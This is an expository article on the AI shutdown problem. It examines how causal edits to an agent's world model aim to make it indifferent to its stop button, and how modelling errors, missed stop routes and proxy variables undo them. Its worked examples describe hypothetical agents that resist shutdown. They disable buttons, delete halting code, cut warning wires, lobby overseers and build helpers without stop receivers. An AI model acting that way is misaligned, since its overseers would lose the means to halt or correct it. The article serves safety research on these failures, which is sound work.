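# How errors in an AI agent's world model defeat causal designs for accepting shutdown

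## How a planning agent can be made indifferent to its stop button

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, often over many steps and with little supervision. The people who run one usually keep a way to halt it, such as a button, a typed command or a message from a monitoring system. Any of these can be the stop signal, and the people or systems entitled to send it are the agent's overseers.

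An agent that plans ahead has a reason to prevent its own shutdown under almost any goal, even if nobody programmed it to dislike stopping. Once halted, it can do nothing more toward its goal, so a plan that prevents the halt scores higher than one that allows it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) treat this as the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* and list what a capable enough agent might consider: disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating the programmers into not pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

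One family of proposals changes the agent's predictions. The agent plans with a deliberately false model of the world, in which its actions cannot affect whether it is stopped, or in which being stopped makes no difference. It then carries out the plan in the real world. These designs are causal because the false model is made by altering a causal model, and their guarantees depend on how it is altered.

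### World models and causal graphs

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, such as a set of equations, a simulator or a trained neural network. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduces the idea with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers to get a score. The model has a variable for each die and one for the score, with arrows from the dice to the score. Each variable has a rule: a die lands on each of its six numbers with probability 1/6, and the score is the sum of the dice. A computer can use these rules to generate sample games or to calculate that a score of 12 has probability 1/36.

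Anyone can also alter the model, for example by putting a 6 on every side of the red die and leaving the other rules alone. The result is an exact model of a different game, with an average score of 9.5 instead of 7. The altered model is mathematically valid but doesn't match the dice on the table, and whether that is a defect depends on what the model is for.

The arrows matter because correlations alone do not determine what an intervention would do. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, the grass is healthy half the time, and the two match in 90% of cases. Someone who sees healthy grass should therefore put the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.9. But the sprinkler affects the grass and not the reverse, so laying fresh healthy turf leaves that probability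 at 0.5, while switching the sprinkler on gives healthy grass with probability 0.9.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with the do-operator. P(sprinkler on | grass healthy) = 0.9 is the probability that the sprinkler is on after observing that the grass is healthy, while P(sprinkler on | do(grass = healthy)) = 0.5 is the probability after intervening to make it healthy. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this with a structural causal model, in which each variable has a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a random term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X but keeps the arrows out of it. New turf therefore gives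 no information about the sprinkler, because the intervention has removed the only arrow connecting them. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with a different function, such as a coin toss, instead of a constant.

### Decisions, goals and incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added decision nodes, for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes, for what it is trying to maximise. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, posts and opinions both influence how often the user clicks, and clicks are the utility. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests without pushing the user towards opinions that make the clicking more predictable. But the diagram contains the path posts → opinions → clicks, so shifting opinions is one way to get clicks.

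Everitt and colleagues call the gain available along such a path an instrumental control incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) glosses it informally as picking out the variables an agent "wants" to influence. The exact definition needs no talk of wanting. Take an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that no other rule beats. Let the agent act on it, but give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. Write U for total utility and U<sub>X_d</sub> for total utility after this substitution. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

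E[U<sub>X_d</sub>] ≠ E[U].

The substitution separates what the decision achieves through X from what it achieves in other ways. If nothing the agent scores depends on X, the agent has no incentive to influence X, even if every optimal policy has the side effect of pushing X in the same direction.

Everitt and colleagues also proved that if no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, there is no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever the numbers. If there is such a path, some set of numbers compatible with the graph will produce the incentive, though the actual numbers may not.

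This asymmetry makes editing the graph attractive as a safety measure, since a designer who breaks the path removes the incentive without having to measure it. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues break the path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. They add that the prediction must reflect the user's original preferences, unaffected by earlier posts. They also note that the method in general requires knowing how the variables causally affect one another.

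### A planner with a stop button

In a simple example, an agent has two periods of work, each with a reward of 10. Between the periods, its overseers press the stop button with probability 0.5, which reduces the second period's reward to 0. Before starting work, the agent can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of reward. Its world model contains a stop variable B, which is meant to represent the real stop signal and is either pressed or unpressed. An arrow runs from the agent's decision to B, and another runs from B to the second period's reward.

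An ordinary planner chooses the action with the higher expected total. Leaving the button alone yields 10 in the first period and an average of 5 in the second, for a total of 15. Disabling it yields 9 in the first period, because disabling subtracts 1, and a certain 10 in the second, for a total of 19, so the planner disables the button.

We can use the definition of an instrumental control incentive to calculate how much the agent gains here by controlling the button, B. Under its best policy, the agent expects 19. If it kept that policy, including the deduction of 1, but the button behaved as though the agent had left it alone, it would expect 9 + 5 = 14. The difference of 5 is the gain from controlling B.

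Now let the same planner work under the intervention do(B = unpressed). The arrow from the decision to B is gone, and B is unpressed whatever the agent does. Leaving the button alone yields 10 + 10 = 20, disabling it yields 9 + 10 = 19, and the planner leaves it alone. The world model after this operation is the edited model. Fixing B in other ways gives the same choice:

| Model in which the agent plans | Leave the button | Disable the button | Choice |
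|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 15 | 19 | Disable |
| do(B = unpressed) | 20 | 19 | Leave |
| do(B = pressed) | 10 | 9 | Leave |
| B set by a coin toss beyond the agent's influence | 15 | 14 | Leave |

In each edited model, disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1 and brings no benefit. Pressing the button brings no benefit either, which matters for agents whose goals would otherwise give them a reason to be stopped. The value at which the designers fix B still affects the agent's other plans. Under do(B = pressed), the agent would never spend effort in the first period to gain something in the second, so designers who want useful work from it will prefer unpressed, or some mixture of the two values.

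The forecast of 20 is wrong, and the designers know it. In reality, overseers still press the button half the time, so the agent will earn 15 on average. It could have earned 19 by disabling the button, so keeping the button working lowers its average earnings by 4.

The edit makes the agent leave the button alone, but the agent still keeps working after overseers press it, because in the edited model no press ever comes and the plan is to work through both periods. Stopping requires a separate trigger, a piece of code that watches for the stop signal and halts the agent when it arrives. The trigger isn't enough without the edit, because with these numbers the unedited agent disables the button before anyone can press it.

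The trigger responds to the real signal, but the edit changes a variable inside a model, so the designers must ensure that the variable corresponds to the signal.

### Holtman's planning worlds

Holtman worked this idea out for agents that learn while they act. Drawing on Pearl's theory, he uses causal influence diagrams to specify agents, where previously they were a tool for analysing them. He draws two diagrams for each agent. One, the learning world, represents the agent's actual situation, in which it acts, its environment changes, and a record of observations builds up. A learning system turns that record into a function that predicts how the environment will respond. Holtman requires this function to be a good enough approximation for the application, since perfect learning is impossible in a complex environment.

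The planning world is a model that the agent's software can rebuild at every time step. It starts from the current state of the environment, uses learned predictions to simulate what happens next, and includes a reward function that scores outcomes. The agent computes the policy that scores highest in the planning world, then takes the corresponding action in the real world. Holtman calls the agent a factual planner if its planning world projects the real future as accurately as the learning system allows. If the designers deliberately made the planning world differ from reality, the agent is a counterfactual planner and its planning world is an edited model.

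His safety-interlock agent has an operating mode, go or stop. In go mode it takes whatever action the planning world recommends. In stop mode it performs a null action at every step from then on. Any of three interlocks switches the mode to stop:

- somebody presses the stop button;
- the running time passes a preset maximum, in case the overseers are no longer able to act;
- the total reward the agent can expect in its planning world passes a preset maximum, which Holtman treats as a sign that its power has grown faster than overseers can follow.

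The planning world contains none of these interlocks. If a plan there leads people to press the button, the planned agent carries on as before, so it gains nothing directly by preventing the press. Because the planning world determines the real agent's actions, the real agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press either.

The edit do(B = unpressed) removes the arrows into the stop variable, so no action can cause a press, whereas Holtman's edit removes the variable's influence on everything else, so a press can happen but changes nothing. For the agent with two periods of work, both edits break the path from decision through button to reward and give 20 against 19.

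Under Holtman's definition, an agent is indifferent to a variable if its expected utility stays the same whatever behaviour is written over that variable in the planning world. The safety-interlock agent meets this definition for the button. An agent planning under do(B = unpressed) does not, because overwriting B with pressed would lower its expected utility from 20 to 10. In its model, the agent cannot influence the button, but the button still affects utility. The literature calls both kinds of design indifferent, and the difference between them does not create an incentive to disable the button.

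Holtman anticipates an objection from economics that a sufficiently intelligent agent should eventually learn to remove the interlocks, because they stand between it and its reward. He replies that this argument confuses two agents. The reward function belongs to the agent in the planning world, where there is no interlock to remove. The program that acts in the real world follows a policy computed elsewhere. It can still be described as a maximiser if it is assigned a reward of 1 for each action that matches its policy, but it then already earns the maximum. This reply holds for a program built to this specification, but not necessarily for a system that acquired its policy in another way, such as by training on real outcomes.

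A related design deals with goals that the designers got wrong. Suppose they want an agent to maximise human happiness and begin with a reward function that counts smiling people. The agent finds that smile-inducing drugs raise the count, so the designers want to replace the function with one that leaves out people on those drugs. Holtman gives the agent an input terminal through which people can send a new reward function while it runs. The terminal can also carry an emergency stop button, which sends a reward function prepared in advance for that purpose.

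A factual planner has an incentive to seize this terminal. Suppose the current reward function counts new paperclips, and the agent has two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, for a reward of 10 in this time step and at most 10 in the next. Or it can type in a new reward function that always returns 10<sup>10000</sup>, for a reward of 0 now and 10<sup>10000</sup> in the next step. The planner chooses the second action because the total reward is larger. Holtman observes that even a 1% chance of winning a fight with the people in its way would be enough for the planner to start one.

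The counterfactual version reroutes the arrows in the planning world so that every future reward depends on the function the terminal is sending at the moment of planning. It also deletes the arrows from the terminal's signal to the agent's actions. Typing in the enormous reward function still earns 0 in the first step and no longer adds anything in the second, so the agent earns 10 more by making paperclips. The agent rereads the terminal at each time step, which takes the place of the trigger. When people send a new function, the agent reads it at the next step and builds its next planning world around it, so it accepts the correction without having had a direct reason to invite or prevent it.

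None of these definitions contains the do-operator. Holtman considers Pearl's notation ill suited to edited worlds as complicated as his, so he specifies each one by redrawing its diagram. He starts with a faithful projection of the agent's environment, finds every path from a decision to a utility node that runs through the variable in question, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. Some edit will always achieve this. In the extreme case, the designer can delete all the utility nodes, but the agent is then completely indifferent and no longer pursues its goal, so the designer has to choose edits that preserve useful behaviour.

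### Origins in utility indifference

The earliest version changed the agent's goal but not its predictions. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI wired to explosives that a person in another room can detonate. Before acting against its makers, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as success, it would have no reason to do so, and the detonator would most likely still work when needed.

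Armstrong chooses an event on which the explosion depends and corrects the utility of every possible world in which that event occurs. The correction subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds that share the same history up to that point but in which the event does not occur. In the example with two periods of work, an agent that leaves its button alone gets a utility of 10 if it is stopped and 20 if it is not. The correction raises the 10 to 20, so leaving the button alone is worth 20 and disabling it is worth 19. Using do(B = unpressed) gives the same figures, but with the correction the agent still assigns the correct probability of 0.5 to a press.

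Armstrong proved that the agent's decisions before the event no longer depend on how probable the event is. He advised using something like a quantum measurement for the event, so that its probability would stay constant. This would also prevent the agent from discovering beforehand that one of the outcomes was impossible, in which case calculating the correction would mean dividing zero by zero.

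Soares and colleagues checked this technique against a list of requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no reason to prevent or cause a press. It should build only successors that also obey, and it should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not meet these requirements. If the reward is too low, the agent prevents the button press, as the ordinary planner does when the reward for stopping is 0. If it is too high, such as 15 in place of the second period's 10, the agent does best by getting itself stopped, and if it could not reach the button, it might behave badly enough to make someone else press it.

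A correcting term like Armstrong's makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that, until it sees whether the button is pressed, the corrected agent acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button. Adjusting the agent's goal therefore produces the same behaviour as giving it a false belief about the button, which connects the older work to the causal designs.

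It also revealed two faults in the corrected agent. The agent will not give up anything, however small, to ensure that the machinery it builds can be stopped. It also reasons as if it had observed that the button will not be pressed, so it considers only futures in which the button stays up.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a coin toss in which heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because if the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button after tails could stop the coin from landing tails.

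This manoeuvre is useless under do(B = unpressed), because the intervention cuts the arrow from the arm to the button. The coin remains fair, and the toss is worth 5 with or without the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that some counterfactual reasoning like this might fix the fault, but left it for later work to investigate.

A later design, proposed by Jessica Taylor, averages the agent's scores in two edited models, one for its normal goal with an intervention that keeps the button up, and one for a shutdown goal with an intervention that presses it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this causal indifference. It gives the agent a reason to prepare for a stop but not to influence whether one comes. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor traced two faults in the design to the odd beliefs that the edits create.

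### What the result rests on

The comparison of 20 with 19 is a fact about the edited model. It protects the real button only on the following assumptions.

1. The edit applies to the right variable. B must stand for the event by which overseers actually stop the agent. If it stands for a button on the wall and they stop the agent by withdrawing its access to a server, the intervention leaves its reasons for guarding that access untouched.

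2. The edit covers every route. The path test applies to the arrows in the diagram, so a way of avoiding or profiting from a stop that bypasses B keeps its value in the agent's calculations.

3. The variable keeps its meaning. An agent that goes on learning may come to represent its situation differently, and B has to go on standing for the same event after it does.

4. The planner really uses the edited model. The agent must choose its actions by the edited predictions even while its observations contradict them. Everitt, commenting on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a later design built on the do-operator, counted among the central unsolved problems that of "making an agent that doesn't override its hard-coded false beliefs".

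## Which modelling errors matter and which do not

Misspecification is any accidental difference between W, the world model the agent has learned, and T, a causal model that describes the agent's situation correctly. W might lack a variable, have an arrow that points the wrong way, or have a correct arrow with the wrong numbers. The deliberate edit that makes the agent's planning model false does not count as misspecification, because it is a separate step that comes after W. Even an agent whose W matches T in every detail therefore plans with a false forecast.

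Holtman notes that his model of the dice game can be a theory of the game or a specification of how to play it. Suppose someone rolls two ones and writes down a score of 12. If the model is a theory that the score is the sum of the dice, this observation refutes it. If the model is a specification, the player has made a mistake. The edit do(B = unpressed) is a specification, so a real button press does not refute it. The rest of W is a theory, which observations can correct.

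The designers' diagram can also be wrong. If it omits one of the ways of stopping the agent, the edit will not cover it, however accurate W is.

### Sorting errors by their place in the graph

An error matters for shutdown if it gives the agent a reason to interfere with being stopped. In the example with two periods of work, planning under do(B = unpressed) with an accurate W yields 20 for leaving the button alone and 19 for disabling it. Four errors in W have these effects on the totals:

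| What the agent believes | What is true | Leave | Disable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers press with probability 0.9 | Probability 0.5 | 20 | 19 | Leave |
| The second period is worth 100 | Worth 10 | 110 | 109 | Leave |
| The disabled button's parts are worth 2 | Worth nothing | 20 | 21 | Disable |
| Losing the reward causes the press | The press causes the loss | 15 | 19 | Disable |

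The first error concerns what causes a press, and the intervention deletes that part of the model. Without the intervention, a planner that assigns probability p to a press expects 10 + 10(1 − p) from leaving the button alone and 19 from disabling it, so it disables the button whenever p is above 0.1. With the intervention, the choice does not depend on p. The agent could believe that overseers press only on Fridays, and it would still choose the same action. This is a real advantage, because people's decisions are among the hardest things in the environment to predict. But the intervention deletes only the function for B. If W also contains a mistaken arrow from the overseers' mood to the agent's reward, the intervention leaves that arrow in place.

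Overestimating the value of the second period is also harmless, because the error adds the same amount to both totals and so leaves the difference between them at 1.

The third error gives the agent a motive unrelated to being stopped. In Holtman's version, the agent is indifferent to the signal its input terminal sends, but it could still use the terminal as spare parts or scrap metal for making paperclips. He suggests placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. These measures work only if the learning system represents them correctly, so he also advises making them obvious to it.

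In the last row, the agent has the arrow between the button and the reward backwards. In T, disabling the button prevents a press, and a press removes the second period's reward. In this W, disabling the button secures the reward directly, and the button goes down whenever the reward is lost. The intervention on B cuts the arrow from the reward to the button but leaves the arrow from the decision to the reward in place. Leaving the button alone yields 10 + 5 and disabling it yields 9 + 10, the same as for a planner with no edit, so the edit has no effect even though the designers carried it out correctly.

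### The threshold for a missed route

Overseers often have more than one way to stop an agent. Suppose they can also type a command that calls the same halting routine as the button. Disabling the button now means deleting that routine, which still has a cost of 1 but also blocks the command. The designers forgot about the command when they chose the edit. In the model edited by do(B = unpressed), the button is never pressed, but the command can still arrive with probability q, the residual stop probability.

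Leaving the routine alone then yields 10 + 10(1 − q) = 20 − 10q, and deleting it yields 9 + 10 = 19, so the agent deletes the routine when q is above 0.1. At q = 0.05 it expects 19.5 from leaving the routine alone and does so, but at q = 0.3 it expects only 17 and deletes it.

The path test cannot supply this threshold, since the graphical results of Everitt and colleagues do not help in comparing the strength of incentives.

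The threshold of 0.1 depends on the values in the example, so it is not a general safety margin. If interfering loses the agent c units of value and the remaining work is worth V, the agent interferes when qV is greater than c, so the threshold for q is c/V. With c at 1 and a hundred further periods worth 10 each, V is 1,000 and the threshold falls to 0.001. An agent with a long job and a low c will therefore respond to a route so unlikely that its designers might have ignored it. Raising c raises the threshold. If c is 5 and only one period remains, q has to exceed 0.5.

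Errors that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. Suppose q is 0.02 and the second period is really worth 10. An agent that knows this expects 19.8 from leaving the routine alone and 19 from deleting it, so it leaves the routine alone. An agent that overestimates the second period at 100 expects 108 from leaving the routine alone and 109 from deleting it, so it deletes the routine.

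### How a better model can make the agent less safe

The q in this calculation is a probability in the agent's edited model, so the true frequency of typed commands doesn't affect the agent's plans until the agent learns about it. Suppose overseers send the command in 30% of runs, but W has no variable for it. The agent compares 20 with 19 and leaves the halting routine alone. Then it reads a log of earlier runs and adds the command to W with the correct probability. It now compares 17 with 19 and deletes the routine, so its overseers lose both ways of stopping it even though its predictions have improved.

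A false belief in a second route does the same damage. If no typed command exists but the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 that one does, it deletes the routine to avoid an imaginary halt, which also disables the real button.

An agent's ignorance lasts longer when it comes from an edit than from an error. Holtman considers deleting some of people's weapons from the planning world, so that the agent ignores them when it weighs up a fight. He describes the emergency stop button on his input terminal as one such invisible weapon. The software can repeat the deletion every time it builds the planning world, so new observations do not undo it, whereas they can fill a gap in the agent's data. Designers who depend on such a gap need the agent to stay badly informed about one of the things they most need to keep working.

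Ignorance also doesn't prevent accidents. If rerouting the cable that carries the typed command saves half a unit, an agent that doesn't know what the cable carries will reroute it. So will an agent that knows but plans under an edit that makes it indifferent to the command, because the command has no value in its calculations.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes this limit with two terms. A part of the environment is manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm there, and stable if actions not intended to cause harm are unlikely to do so. A puzzle box is both, since pressing it in the right places takes it apart but careless handling does not. Removing the agent's incentive to cause harm is enough only where the environment is stable, so designers must also make the stop mechanism hard to break by accident. Finding an ordinary behaviour that breaks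 the mechanism shows that it is unstable, but the paper leaves open how to prove that a system is stable.

Holtman lists accidents of this kind among the ways his safety-interlock agent could fail. Errors in the learned predictions might make the best action in the planning world one that damages an interlock in reality, or a random exploratory action might damage one. He argues that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight. But each additional mechanism is another way to halt the agent, and any that the edit misses adds to q once the agent learns of it.

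### Why good predictions may hide the error

More data will not necessarily correct a wrong causal model. According to Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen's *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), an agent can predict some variables from others if its graph is Markov equivalent to the true one, meaning that both imply the same conditional independences among the variables, but to predict the effects of interventions its graph must be identical to the true one. Otherwise, for some parameter values, the agent will be wrong about some intervention. In the sprinkler example, an arrow from grass to sprinkler fits the records exactly as well as the true arrow, and distinguishing them requires an intervention such as laying new turf.

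The model with the backwards arrow also fits the record perfectly, because in this example every press goes with a lost reward and every unpressed button with a full one. The agent can therefore treat either as the cause of the other. A log of the order of events would show which arrow is right, since the press comes first, but a log with only one line of totals for each run would not.

Ordinary performance would not expose the mistake either. Ambuehl and colleagues report a result by the economist Ran Spiegler on when an agent with a wrong graph still judges its own action correctly. The agent must act before it observes anything. Some graph Markov equivalent to its own must also have a direct arrow between every two variables in the group made up of the action and all the variables the agent scores, and no arrow into that group from outside. The model with the backwards arrow meets these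 conditions, since an arrow links the action and the reward, and the reward has no other cause in the graph. Without the edit, the agent correctly expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 19 from disabling it. Its graph is good enough for its own decisions and fails only when the designers intervene on B.

### Wrong conclusions from accurate data

An agent can keep a wrong graph even when the data contradict it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) belongs to an economic literature on agents that persistently hold the wrong model of how their data arise. In that literature, Spiegler works out what such an agent believes when it fits its graph to accurate, unlimited data.

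Spiegler (2017), *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, gives numbers for his example of the dieter, which involves a useless dietary supplement. A person is healthy half the time, whether or not they take it. A chemical in the blood is abnormal only when the person is ill and has not taken the supplement. The supplement and the illness both affect the chemical, but the person believes that the supplement affects the chemical, which in turn affects health.

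Let α be the share of occasions on which the person takes the supplement. The supplement always produces a normal chemical level. Without it, the level is normal half the time, and never when the person is ill. When the level is normal, the person is healthy in a fraction 1/(1 + α) of cases. Because the person believes the chemical causes health, they expect to be healthy with probability 1/(1 + α) if they take the supplement, and with half that probability if they don't. The perceived benefit is 0.5/(1 + α), which is between 0.25 and 0.5, although the true benefit is zero. If the supplement costs the equivalent of 0.4, the person settles into taking it a quarter of the time.

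In the data, people who take the supplement and people who don't are equally healthy, so comparing them directly would show the person's mistake. But the person's graph requires only two comparisons, supplement with chemical and chemical with health. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2014) gives one way this could happen. Every record lacks either whether someone took the supplement or their state of health, so the person has to combine the two kinds of record.

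The same arithmetic applies to an agent that mistakes a warning light for the cause of its shutdown. Suppose overseers halt the agent in half its runs, and the light comes on whenever they do, unless the agent has given up 1 unit of reward to cut the light's wire. If the second period is worth 10, the agent estimates the gain from cutting the wire at between 2.5 and 5, so it cuts the wire every time. It earns 14 on average instead of 15, and its overseers lose the warning light.

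Sometimes the agent's own behaviour hides the error. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, studies a forecaster who observes a quantity θ and predicts an outcome equal to θ plus noise. The outcome affects a second variable, which the forecaster mistakes for an independent cause of the outcome. If the forecast does not affect the second variable, and the noise in that variable is as large as the noise in the outcome, the forecaster announces θ/2. If each unit of the forecast lowers the second variable by one unit, the forecaster announces θ, the correct forecast. The forecaster's causal graph is equally wrong in both cases, but in the second case the forecaster's results do not reveal the error.

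This protection depends on how people behave. In Spiegler (2023), *Behavioral Causal Inference*, education has no effect on earnings, but social background does. If better-off people got more education, people who ignore background would credit education for the difference in earnings. People who take background into account see that education doesn't raise earnings and don't invest in it, whatever their background. Education and background are then unrelated, so even people who ignore background reach the right answer. With other mixtures of people, the protection can disappear entirely. An edit to a stop variable also changes what an agent does, so a graph that caused no trouble before the edit may cause trouble afterwards.

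### What a good enough world model requires

Holtman requires a world model to do more than fit past observations well. He calls a learning system reasonable if, from some point on, its learned prediction function L is certain to satisfy L ≈ S, where S is how the environment really responds. The test of closeness could be a minimum benchmark score. For agents with limited sensors, the predicted sensor readings must approximately match the real ones from every state and for every action, both at the start and one step later.

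A more limited criterion would test L only on the combinations of state and action in the agent's record. Holtman shows that this guarantees little, because a giant lookup table that stores the state that followed each recorded state can score perfectly without using the agent's action. If the reward depends only on the states that follow, an agent planning with this table expects the same reward from every action, so it has no incentive either to disable its stop button or to leave it alone.

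His other example is a model that includes the agent's own computer, which the agent might have learned about by reading its design documents online. In this model, the simulated computer moves the agent's motors regardless of which action the planner is considering. This model can also fit the record perfectly, but it fails the full criterion because that criterion covers actions the agent has never taken.

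Holtman's remedy is a learning system that prefers the more compact of two functions that fit the record equally well. He expects this usually to produce a model that responds properly to actions if the record is large, and especially if the agent explores at random. Richens and Everitt, whom Ambuehl and colleagues cite, also prove that an agent able to generalise well across many altered environments must have learned a causal model. But an agent can learn by trial what disabling its stop button does only by disabling it. Holtman considers random exploration a danger to the interlocks, and he would switch it off whenever something enters the protected zones around the agent's computer and sensors. The record is therefore likely to contain the least data about the stop mechanism, where the edit depends most on W being right.

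Designers can fill part of this gap. Everitt and colleagues note that many causal relationships follow directly from how people build an agent and its objective. The wiring of a stop button is one example. Designers can also experiment on the button by holding it up or pressing it at random, regardless of what the agent does. This applies the do-operator in the real world and would expose the backwards arrow. With the button held up, the mistaken model still predicts that an agent that leaves the button alone will lose half of its second-period rewards, but the agent loses none.

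The same experiment can uncover a missed route, because a run that halts while the button is held unpressed must have another cause. The number of runs needed depends on the threshold. If q were 0.1, 29 runs in a row without a halt would happen less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a q of 0.001 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs. In all of them, overseers would have to use their other means of stopping the agent as often as they normally do.

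Experiments help less with edits that block some causal paths from an action and leave others open. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* notes that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects such an edit relies on. Designers then have to calculate those effects from an assumed causal model, and any error in that model carries over into the edit.

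## Intervening on the wrong variable or on a proxy

Before designers can apply do(B = unpressed), they have to decide which variable B is. Even a world model that matches reality in every detail has separate variables for a finger on a button, a voltage in a cable and a number in a computer's memory, and none is labelled "the event by which people stop me". The edit's effects depend on which variable the designers choose. There are more candidates if people can stop the agent without a button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for this by replacing the button with a more general shutdown request.

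### From a reason to a halt

When overseers stop an agent, several things happen in order. Something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to stop it. They decide to do so, and one of them presses the button. The press sends a signal along a wire, and the signal changes the value in an input register, a small piece of memory where the agent's computer stores incoming data. The halting code reads the register and halts the agent, which then loses its remaining reward:

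reason → decision → press → signal → register → halt → lost reward

In most runs these variables change together, so a designer looking only at records could take any of them to be the stop variable. The choice matters because an intervention cuts only the arrows into the chosen variable. The agent then gains nothing by tampering with earlier links to change that variable. But a later link can still fail by itself, and a halt that begins there deprives the agent of its second period.

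We can add these failures to the example with two periods of work. Suppose overseers have a good reason to stop the agent in 40% of runs and always act on it. They also decide to stop it in one-sixth of the other runs, out of caution or by mistake, so they decide to stop it in half of all runs. Somebody leans on the button by accident in 2% of runs, the wire carries a stray signal in 1%, and the register changes by itself in 0.2%. The agent can give up 1 unit of reward to delete the halting code, which prevents a halt from any of these causes and guarantees it a reward of 19.

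| Variable fixed at "no stop" | Causes of a halt left in the edited model | q | Leave the code | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Unfounded decisions, accidental presses, stray signals, register errors | 0.19 | 18.1 | Delete |
| Decision | Accidental presses, stray signals, register errors | 0.03 | 19.7 | Leave |
| Press | Stray signals, register errors | 0.012 | 19.9 | Leave |
| Signal | Register errors | 0.002 | 19.98 | Leave |
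| Register | None | 0 | 20 | Leave |

### What each choice leaves worth changing

If the edit fixes the reason for a stop at "none", the agent plans as though nothing will happen that would justify one. It still expects some unfounded stops, so it gains by talking overseers out of them or by deleting the shutdown code. Deleting the code also blocks justified stops.

An agent can obey a stop signal and still try to influence the decision to send it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory in a toy world, where the public will eventually decide to end petrol car production and press a button to stop it. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and loses it 2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. In each time step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press. When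 it had no lobbying power, it built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards. It lobbied for a later press at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. Lobbying means building one fewer petrol car, which loses the agent 2, but each time step of delay gains it 10.

If an edit to the agent's world model fixes the overseers' decision at "keep running", then in that model, changing their minds no longer affects whether they stop the agent. The agent still gains by protecting the button from accidental presses. A hinged plastic cover would do this, and the overseers might welcome it. A locked steel box would also do it, but would keep the overseers from pressing the button. The agent has no reason to prefer the cover, because in its model nobody ever wants to press the button. Some designers choose a closely related variable, such as whether a person tries to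 press the button.

If the design intervenes on the press, the agent also has nothing to gain by boxing in the button. But it does gain by preventing stray signals, which it could do by shielding the wire or cutting it. If cutting is easier, the agent cuts the wire.

Intervening on the signal or the register leaves the fewest causes of a halt in the model, but both variables belong to one device. Editing the register does not affect a typed command that reaches the halting code by another route.

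**The halt itself.** An edit that fixes the halt at "never" also covers the typed command, and even a power cut if the designers define halting broadly enough. But the agent then sees no harm in letting its battery run down or damaging its own computer. Holtman describes a related danger in his planning worlds, where the planned actions do not depend on the agent's computer continuing to work. The agent would be mostly indifferent to the parts between the computer's input and output registers, and might crash the computer by pushing some of them aside to reach the input registers.

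These considerations favour an edit late in the chain for a single planner with a long job. If the work after the possible stop is worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold for q falls to 0.01, and an edit to the press no longer protects the halting code. If the work is worth 1,000, the threshold is 0.001, and only the register edit still works out of the five in the table.

The choice changes if the agent can build helpers. Suppose it builds a helper that will earn 10 in the second period, from a kit that includes a receiver for the same stop button. Removing the receiver lowers the payoff by half a unit. If the edit fixes the agent's own register, the button still goes down half the time in the edited model and halts the helper. The helper is then worth about 5 with its receiver and 9.5 without it, so the agent removes the receiver. If the edit instead fixes the press, the helper is worth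 about 9.9 with its receiver, and the agent leaves it in.

Holtman expects his safety-interlock agent to build helpers without interlocks, because interlocks would lower the reward in the planning world. He considers the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved. Designers could fix the values of both the press and the register, which would protect the halting code and the helper's receiver in this example, but they would have to identify two variables correctly instead of one.

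### A light on the panel

Suppose pressing the stop button also turns on a light on its panel. In the agent's records, the light was on in every run that ended in a halt and off in every other run. The designers search the learned world model for the variable that best predicts a halt, find "panel light on", and mistake it for the stop variable.

The light is a proxy. The agent's model correctly has two arrows out of the press, one to the light and one to the halt. The edit do(light = off) cuts the arrow to the light and keeps the light off in the edited model, as the designers intended. But the arrow to the halt remains, so leaving the button alone is worth 15 and disabling it is worth 19, the same as with no edit. The agent therefore disables the button.

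A proxy can also be a cause of the press. If overseers always pressed the button when a monitoring system's fault alarm sounded, the alarm would be correlated with the press. Silencing the alarm in the model would not prevent the press, and the totals would again be 15 and 19.

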